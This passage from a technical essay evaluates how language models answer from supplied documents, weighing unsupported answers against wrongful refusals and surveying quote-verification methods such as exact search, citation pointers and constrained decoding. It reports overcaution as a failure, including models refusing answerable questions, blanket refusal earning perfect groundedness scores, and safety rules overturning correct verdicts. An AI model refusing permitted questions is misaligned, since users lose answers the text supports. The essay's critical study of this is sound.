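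Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the lost accuracy a "safety tax", and their abstract presents it as a general effect of strict prompts. In this test, only ChatGPT-5-mini lost much accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 invented less and lost almost no accuracy, while the other two models hardly changed.

### A perfect score for refusing everything

A model that answers "Not mentioned" to every question never invents anything, so its groundedness is 100% and its other scores are zero. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking". They found it by plotting each score against text length and the depth of the facts. For ChatGPT-5-mini, the strict prompt made groundedness nearly perfect in the same areas where extraction and inference failed, mostly long texts with the facts in the middle or later. The high score there probably means the model was refusing whether or not the story had the answer.

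A second test distributed ten facts through a text of maximum length in nine patterns. These included spreading the facts evenly and concentrating them around the middle or towards the ends. When the facts followed a bell curve around the middle, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 60% on extraction, 60% on inference and 80% on groundedness with the ordinary prompt. With the strict prompt it scored 0%, 0% and 100%, the same scores it would get by refusing every question.

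Ebrahimzadeh and Salili read too much into this second test. In another pattern centred on the middle, the Lorentzian, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 0%, 0% and 100% with both prompts, so the strict instruction can't be the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same when the facts were in two clusters. Each pattern had only one quiz per prompt, with all 30 answers in one reply, so one blanket refusal is enough to produce such a result. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a probability of about one in 100,000 that chance explains the Lorentzian failure, but their test treats ten answers from the same reply as independent.

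### A cautious model and a bold one

Suppose someone asks 100 questions about a set of contracts, and the contracts contain the answers to 80 of them. This example uses invented numbers and treats every wrong answer as unsupported.

| | Cautious model | Bold model | Model that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 80) | 54 | 74 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals (of 80) | 24 | 2 | 80 |
| Unsupported answers to answerable questions (of 80) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
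| Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions (of 20) | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct refusals (of 20) | 19 | 8 | 20 |

The cautious model gives 3 unsupported answers and 24 wrongful refusals, while the bold one gives 16 and 2. The cautious model also answers 20 fewer questions correctly. If an unsupported answer does *c* times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the total harm is 24 + 3*c* for the cautious model and 2 + 16*c* for the bold one, so the cautious model is better when *c* is above 22/13, or about 1.7. An invented contract clause may well be that much worse than a refusal, since a person who gets a refusal can still read the contract. But if only 5 of the 100 questions lacked an answer and both models kept the same error rates, *c* would have to be above 5 for the cautious model to be better.

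Real models can be as lopsided as these. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single-passage questions, but refused over 60% of the answerable ones. The answerable questions had slight ambiguities or other flaws that a competent reader could resolve, so GPT-4o probably refuses ordinary questions less often.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that were told to answer from the supplied documents and to admit when the evidence was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining, doing so correctly 95% of the time in Japanese and 97% in English. It also had the highest average rate of wrongful refusals across the two languages, refusing 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English, even though the English questions were translations of the Japanese ones.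 GPT-5 declined correctly 90% and 93% of the time but wrongly refused only 4% and 9% of the answerable questions, so a model can be nearly as careful without refusing so much. Each language had only 54 answerable questions, so small differences mean little.

### The same kind of instruction on a short text

A strict instruction can work very well when the text is short. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) used three-part questions with material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether a degree qualifies, what English score is needed and whether a 70% average is enough, but the material covers only the degree and the English score. When given the material but no instruction on how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%.

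Mohammadi then told the models to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. Haiku 4.5 never refused a part that the material covered, while Llama's wrongful refusals rose from 1% to 7%.

Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from the strict prompt in the Balzac test, most likely because the ordinary prompt already restricted it to the text. It is also much easier to tell what is missing from a few paragraphs than from a long novel. The instruction "use only the text" may therefore have most of the effect, with "don't make it up" adding little for some models.

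The errors that remained in Mohammadi's test mostly overstated the material. For example, one model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No". The measured error rate depended on the judge. Haiku 4.5 marked 2% of its own answers on covered parts as including an unsupported claim, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked 17% of them.

Every prompt may also need to include the instruction to refuse. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of the training prompts. When the test prompts left out the instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

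Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the effect of adding a refusal rule for three small models that were already told to use only the context. When the passages contained the answer, the rule turned 378 answers into refusals, and 46% of those answers had been correct. When some passages were irrelevant, the rule raised wrongful refusals from 2.2% to 8.7% of the questions the models could answer from good passages. Making the models reason about whether the context was sufficient raised the rate to 11.5%.

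### Relevant passages that don't contain the answer

A model can also make the opposite error, answering when the passages are on the right subject but lack something the answer needs. For example, if a search returns the lease's 30-day rule but not the notice period, the model may still work out a date for the deposit.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. The answer doesn't have to be true, and a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. The paper's automatic rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

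Models declined less often when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable, because passages are supposed to make questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

The models also gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions that they could guess, and others needed one more fact that they knew from training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing every time the context is insufficient. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of answers that were correct by up to 2–10%. This method suits general knowledge questions better than questions about contracts,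 where a correct answer still needs support in the text.

Newer models still often fail to refuse when the text is insufficient. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models related but insufficient documents for 227 workplace requests. Correct refusals ranged from 6.6% for a Qwen3 model to 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Requests that included an explicit rule for insufficient documents produced significantly more refusals in only two models. Miao and colleagues didn't assign the rule at random, so the requests with and without it may have differed in difficulty.

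By contrast, Setiawan's small models answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was missing and the prompt told them to abstain. Each question asked for one short fact, and the reply format had a separate field for "answer" or "abstain". The workplace requests were more open-ended and came with many formatting rules, which may have made it easier for models to write something from partial evidence. Having the model record its decision in a separate field may help, but no experiment here tests the effect of that field alone.

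The same small models did much worse when one passage contained a false answer, such as the wrong singer of a song. They answered 41.6% of these questions despite the rule, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one. Setiawan counts them as failures, although the answers that repeated the passage were grounded in it.

### What an empty extract means

With an extraction step, the model must show what it found before it decides whether to answer. An empty extract is a clear signal to refuse, and in answer-from-extracts, software can enforce the refusal by skipping the second call.

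That works only if the model extracts nothing when the text contains no support. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) reports that language models extracted "evidence" from many irrelevant passages of research papers. For a query about downsampling, a way of shrinking a dataset, several models quoted passages on merging labels or on dataset sizes. Forcing models to quote exactly doesn't seem to change this. When Signé and colleagues did so, the models recognised unanswerable questions about as well as before.

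The model writes "No relevant quotes" both when the text has no answer and when the search missed it. Suppose the extraction step finds nothing for 5% of answerable questions and correctly returns nothing for 75% of unanswerable ones. With 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, 4 extracts are wrongly empty and 15 are correctly empty, so a refusal based on an empty extract is right 79% of the time. With 95 answerable questions and 5 unanswerable ones, more than half of the refusals are wrong. When a document answers nearly everything people ask about it, an empty extract is a reason to search again.

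Many failed searches still return some relevant text rather than an empty extract, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse. Diehl and Lim's model gave 1,248 wrong answers without having read all the needed paragraphs, and in 1,047 of those cases it had missed only one.

Models are also worse at noticing missing facts than at checking the facts present. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models compare medical notes with transcripts of the consultations. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the flawed note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time (chance is 50%). Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped, but the two methods that did this still flagged only 25% and 37% of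 the notes with omissions. For the lease, this suggests asking separately about subletting, lodgers and transferring the tenancy, instead of asking whether anything is relevant.

Exact word searches can also make it easier to see when a text contains no support for an answer. A similarity search returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant, whereas a search for required words can return nothing. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed the supporting passages and found fewer unsupported answers when a model wrote such searches. But a search for "sublet" will miss a clause that uses "underlet", so the model still has to try other words.

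A model can also refuse when it has all the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 claims that a small model's fact-checking system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and the system's safety rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. One rule required the model to mark at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict. Checks meant to stop unsupported answers can therefore cause wrongful refusals.

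### What a fair test has to report

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) balances its test by pairing each answerable question with a matching unanswerable one, so a system that always refuses scores 50%. On two of its datasets, nine of the eleven systems it compared with its own method scored below 50%.

The test should report correct answers, wrongful refusals and unsupported answers for the answerable questions, and correct refusals and unsupported answers for the unanswerable ones. It also needs to give the number of questions of each kind, because the better prompt can depend on the mix. It should give the scores at each text length too, because most of ChatGPT-5-mini's losses on the longest texts did not show in its average.

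An evaluation of an extraction prompt should also report evidence recall and the share of empty extracts for each kind of question. These measures help distinguish failures to find evidence from bad decisions about whether to answer.

Researchers also have to state what counts as a refusal. Under Mohammadi's rules, "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) looks for expressions of uncertainty and might well count the same sentence as a refusal.

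## Making sure a quote is really in the source

A quote counts as evidence only if it comes from the text. A prompt alone can't ensure this, because the model can still write words that aren't in the source. Software can address this by searching the source for each quote, having the model point to sentences instead of copying them, or blocking any word inside a quote that doesn't continue a passage from the source.

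### How often models misquote

Elbakian and Carton checked the quotes from their evidence-first prompt by searching for each one in the document. The table shows the percentage of items for which the model returned no quote that appeared in the document.

| Dataset | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| SciFact | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| WikiAttack | 0.00 | 4.33 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.33 | 25.00 |
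| HealthFC | 15.33 | 0.33 |

We can't tell from these rates how many quotes the models invented. A reply passes if it has one real quote and three invented ones, but fails if its only quote has a changed comma. Elbakian and Carton point out that both high GPT-4 rates come from GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker version they used for the longer documents. The weaker version can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also failed on a quarter of the Evidence Inference articles.

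Most newer models rarely make up a quote, though many still change the wording. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary service. The models worked from up to ten research articles per question and had to back each claim with an excerpt. The table shows the percentage of excerpts that count as genuine under increasingly lenient rules.

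| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 62.1 | 85.5 |

An exact search would have rejected a fifth of GPT-5.4's excerpts, although fewer than 1% were fabricated. Mistral Small 4 fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts. The last two columns depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sorted the mismatches, including its own. It agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 excerpts, so the small differences among the better models mean little. A "faithful paraphrase" is still a misquotation. If a model quotes a lease as "within a month" when the lease has "within 30 days", the difference could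 matter in a dispute.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found a similar split between strong and cheap models. They asked fourteen models 222 medical questions and gave them sections of four clinical guidelines. Allowing for ellipses and formatting, 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotes were genuine, 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 78.8% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. The other eleven models reached at least 94.5%, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%.

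### Searching the source for each quote

The simplest remedy is a program that looks up every quote. It can work like this:

1. Convert the quote and the source to the same plain form, with lower-case letters, straight quotation marks, one kind of dash, single spaces, and no reference markers or bullets.
2. Look for the quote as one continuous string in the source it names.
3. If the quote contains an ellipsis, split it there and look for the pieces in the same order.
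4. If the search fails, reject the quote and withdraw whatever relied on it.

The first three steps follow the rules of Zhang and colleagues. *OpenNovelty* (2026) gives an example of the fourth in its system for judging whether the claims in a research paper are new. If the system concludes without a verified quote that an earlier paper refutes such a claim, the software changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

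With answer-from-extracts, the program can run between the two calls, so the second call never receives an invented extract. With quote-then-answer, the model has already written its answer by the time the program rejects a quote, so the answer may need rewriting too.

Differences in spacing and punctuation often keep a real quote from matching the source. Only 44.8% of Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the guidelines character for character, and another 23.9% matched after the clean-up in step 1.

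Ellipses are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues ignore pieces shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones, but they don't limit what the ellipsis may leave out. "Either side may end the tenancy early by giving … notice in writing" would pass, although it omits the two months. Lawyers also mark small changes with square brackets, as in "[W]here" for a word that began with a small w. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) therefore instructs its automated checker to leave the altered word out of the search. Everything else inside the quotation marks must appear in the court's opinion, or the checker reports the whole sentence as a hallucination.

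With scans and PDFs, the program searches text that other software has extracted from the page, and that text may differ from the original. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used approximate matching, which scores the similarity of two strings from 0 to 100, to check evidence that a model took from climate papers. A quote counted as a hallucination if its score was too low. Excluding text about tables and figures sharply reduced the hallucination rate, to 1.44% with a required score of 80 and 0.63% with 70. Many of the apparent hallucinations were probably real table entries that the PDF software had read differently.

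Approximate matching can accept the errors that matter most. Suppose a model quotes sentence 4 of the lease in full but changes "30 days" to "14 days". The sentence has 103 characters and 101 of them match, so the false quote scores about 98 out of 100 on the usual character-based measure. A safer rule would let spacing and spelling vary but require every number and every "not" to match exactly.

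Another option is to use approximate matching only to find candidates. McCammon (2025) did this in *TimeStampEval* to locate quotes from official records in speech transcripts, where the wording often differs slightly. A program picked out the most similar snippets, and a language model checked them. This improved accuracy on inexact quotes by up to 50 percentage points and cut the cost of each correct result by 87% to 96%. McCammon recommends not using a language model for word-for-word quotes.

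If an exact search finds the quote, its words occur in the program's copy of the source, while an approximate match shows only that the copy contains similar text.

### Pointing to a sentence instead of copying it

Citations, a feature that Anthropic launched for developers in January 2025, works much like asking the model for line numbers, except that software also copies out the cited text. According to Anthropic (2025), the system splits each document into sentences and gives them to the model with the question. The model's answer refers to the sentences it used, and software converts those references into the quoted text and its location in the document. If the tenant asks about the deposit, the model might answer "within 30 days" with a pointer to sentence 4, and the software would copy sentence 4 from the lease.

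Willison compares the built-in feature to "Deterministic Quoting", a pattern the developer Matt Yeung described in April 2024. Software also copies the quotes in Yeung's version, but it took a lot of prompt engineering and complicated code, which the built-in feature makes unnecessary.

In *Citations*, the documentation for its citation feature, Anthropic guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to the supplied documents. This rules out invented quotes, but a pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and some claims may have no pointer. Anthropic warns that a prompt demanding only JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. The feature can't cite images, so the text of a scanned lease must be extracted first, which may introduce errors.

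There is little public evidence of how much the Citations feature helps. Anthropic reports that it improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves, but gives no details of the test. The best-known figure comes from Tarun Amasa, the chief executive of Endex, a customer that makes an AI agent for financial firms. He reported that Citations cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%, but didn't give the number of answers or explain how Endex counted errors. The 10% also combines two kinds of problem, so we can't tell how much of it was invented sources.

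Research on similar systems shows that a model can often cite sentences that are in the source but are irrelevant or don't fully support its statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) used a benchmark in which the model cites numbered sentences from a long text after each statement. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support the statement (citation recall) and whether each of them is relevant (citation precision). On the HotpotQA part, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.4% for recall and 65.8% for precision. That is an old model, and I know of no comparable scores for current ones.

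SelfCite improves the pointers by deleting text and measuring how the model's own probabilities change. Let r be a statement, C the full context and E the cited sentences. The score for a citation is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

The score is high if the model would still write the statement given only the cited sentences, and would be unlikely to write it without them. Suppose a statement that the deposit is due by 31 August cites only sentence 4. Removing sentence 4 should make the statement much less likely, which raises the score. But if the model sees only sentence 4, it lacks the notice period, so the statement is also less likely, which lowers the score. Citing sentences 4 and 5 together should score higher.

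Chuang and colleagues generated ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the best score. For a small model already trained to cite, this raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, and further training on the improved citations raised it to 79.1. The score also provides some evidence about explanation faithfulness, which a search for the quote does not.

### Allowing only source text inside a quote

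The strictest remedy is to restrict the model, as it writes a quote, to text from the source. This goes back to GopherCite, which DeepMind built on its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite to write a claim, the title of a web page and a quote from that page, with special symbols around each part. After the symbol that opens a quote, the software allowed only tokens that continued a passage from the retrieved pages. Even without this restriction, the trained model copied perfectly about 75% of the time.

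Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to show it was true. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 67% of 121 from ELI5. Answers and evidence that people had written and selected for the Natural Questions dataset met both standards 83.5% of the time.

The restriction on quotes can't explain much of those ratings. On Natural Questions, the same model scored 50.4% when raters saw its first answer and 80% when a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best of 64 answers. The second model also let GopherCite abstain. When GopherCite replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, over 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5 met both standards.

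Signé and colleagues turned the restriction into a more general method in September 2026. Constrained Hybrid Decoding needs no special training and works as follows:

1. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket, which starts a quote.
2. The software finds every token that would extend the quote so far into a longer continuous passage of the context.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, except for the closing bracket.
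4. The model picks from what is left, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until it closes the bracket.

If the model has started a quote from the lease with "The landlord returns the deposit within", the next word can only be "30", even if "14" would otherwise be likely.

Signé and colleagues compared this constrained method with free quoting, which only asks models to put their quotes in brackets. The table gives averages over four tests, with free quoting first.

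| Model | Quotes found in the context (%) | Quotes identical to the expected answer (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 → 100.0 | 20.1 → 21.4 | 1.3 → 2.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9 → 98.5 | 24.1 → 28.4 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1 → 100.0 | 32.8 → 32.6 | 1.3 → 2.9 |

Free quoting did worst on a set of medical questions, where only 37.1% of Mistral Nemo's quotes were genuine. With the constrained method, at least 98.1% of quotes were genuine on every test. Its few failures seem to occur when the model produces the opening bracket and the first letter as a single token. The software then doesn't detect the start of a quote, so the model keeps writing without the constraint.

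The method therefore guarantees that a quote is genuine whenever the restriction switches on, but it is slower and sometimes less accurate. When Signé and colleagues added four irrelevant passages to each question about aviation and space, the constrained method slowed from under one second to over four, while free quoting stayed under one. With those passages, Mistral Nemo's quotes also had a lower F1 score with the constraint (0.39) than with free quoting (0.52). None of the tests used long documents (the longest contexts averaged 831 tokens), so the delay on a real contract could be much longer. Developers also need control over the model's token probabilities, which they have with open models but generally not with Claude or GPT.

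Forcing a quote to match the source word for word can also lead the model to quote the wrong passage. Suppose it starts a quote about subletting with "The tenant". In the lease, the next word can only be "pays" or "may", and after "may" the only possible continuation is "keep one cat". The model can end the quote at any point, but if it continues, the quote will match the lease and have nothing to do with subletting.

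Something like this may have happened in an early test of GopherCite. Before any special training, raters approved 20.7% of the ELI5 answers with constrained quotes. When software instead chose the passage most similar to the finished answer, they approved 42.1%. The second method also had eight answers to choose from, so constraining the quotes may not explain the whole gap.

### A real quote and a supported claim

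All of these remedies establish that a quote is in the source, but not that it supports the claim. A system can copy real quotes almost every time and still often choose ones that don't support its answers. Signé and colleagues also tested NEST, a method that copies text from the context mainly to save time. With Qwen3 4B, 99% of the passages it copied were really in the context. But when asked how many planes had flown without meeting safety rules, it copied a single digit and answered 11 instead of 117.

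Much stronger models have a milder form of the problem. In the medical test of Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of its claims (about 43% in each of two repeat runs). GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. Among claims with a genuine quote, the share with full support ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini.

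Most of the unsupported details were additions. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week. The quote mentions the dose and the purpose but not the week. Other claims changed "should" to "must", or applied advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Opus 5 also wrote longer claims than most models, and longer claims are harder for a quote to support in full. But even among claims under 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

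Most of the claims that Opus 5's quotes didn't fully support were supported by the guideline sections it had read. The quotes fully supported 37.1% of claims, but when another model searched those sections, the share rose to 85.1%. Telling the models that their quotes must support every point of a claim helped most of them, but the quotes still fully supported fewer claims than the sections did.

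DeepSeek V4 Flash judged support in this test and agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It was given only the question, the claim and the quotes. That suits a test of what a reader can verify on the spot, but the judge can miss that a quote stops too early. For example, "The landlord returns the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy" seems to support the claim that the tenant will get back the full £900, but the sentence continues "less the cost of any damage". To catch this, the checker also needs the text around the quote.

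A support check can also take into account how much harm an error would do. Kartáč and colleagues have a model break each answer into claims, judge whether the excerpts support each one, and rate from 1 to 5 how much harm it could do if it were wrong. With w as the harm rating and v as 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the score is

1 − Σ w^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ w^2.426.

They chose the exponent so that the most dangerous claims make up half the total weight if each rating occurs equally often. For example, an answer might contain two claims, a drug dose rated 5 and the year of a study rated 1. Its score is 0.98 if only the year lacks support and 0.02 if only the dose does.

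A source can fully support a claim that is false. Menick and colleagues gave GopherCite the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

Menick and colleagues point out that there may be no page stating that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so a system that must quote something can't support the true answer. Similarly, the lease has no term on subletting and no sentence stating that the term is absent, so a program that deletes every claim without a quote would delete the correct answer to the tenant's question.
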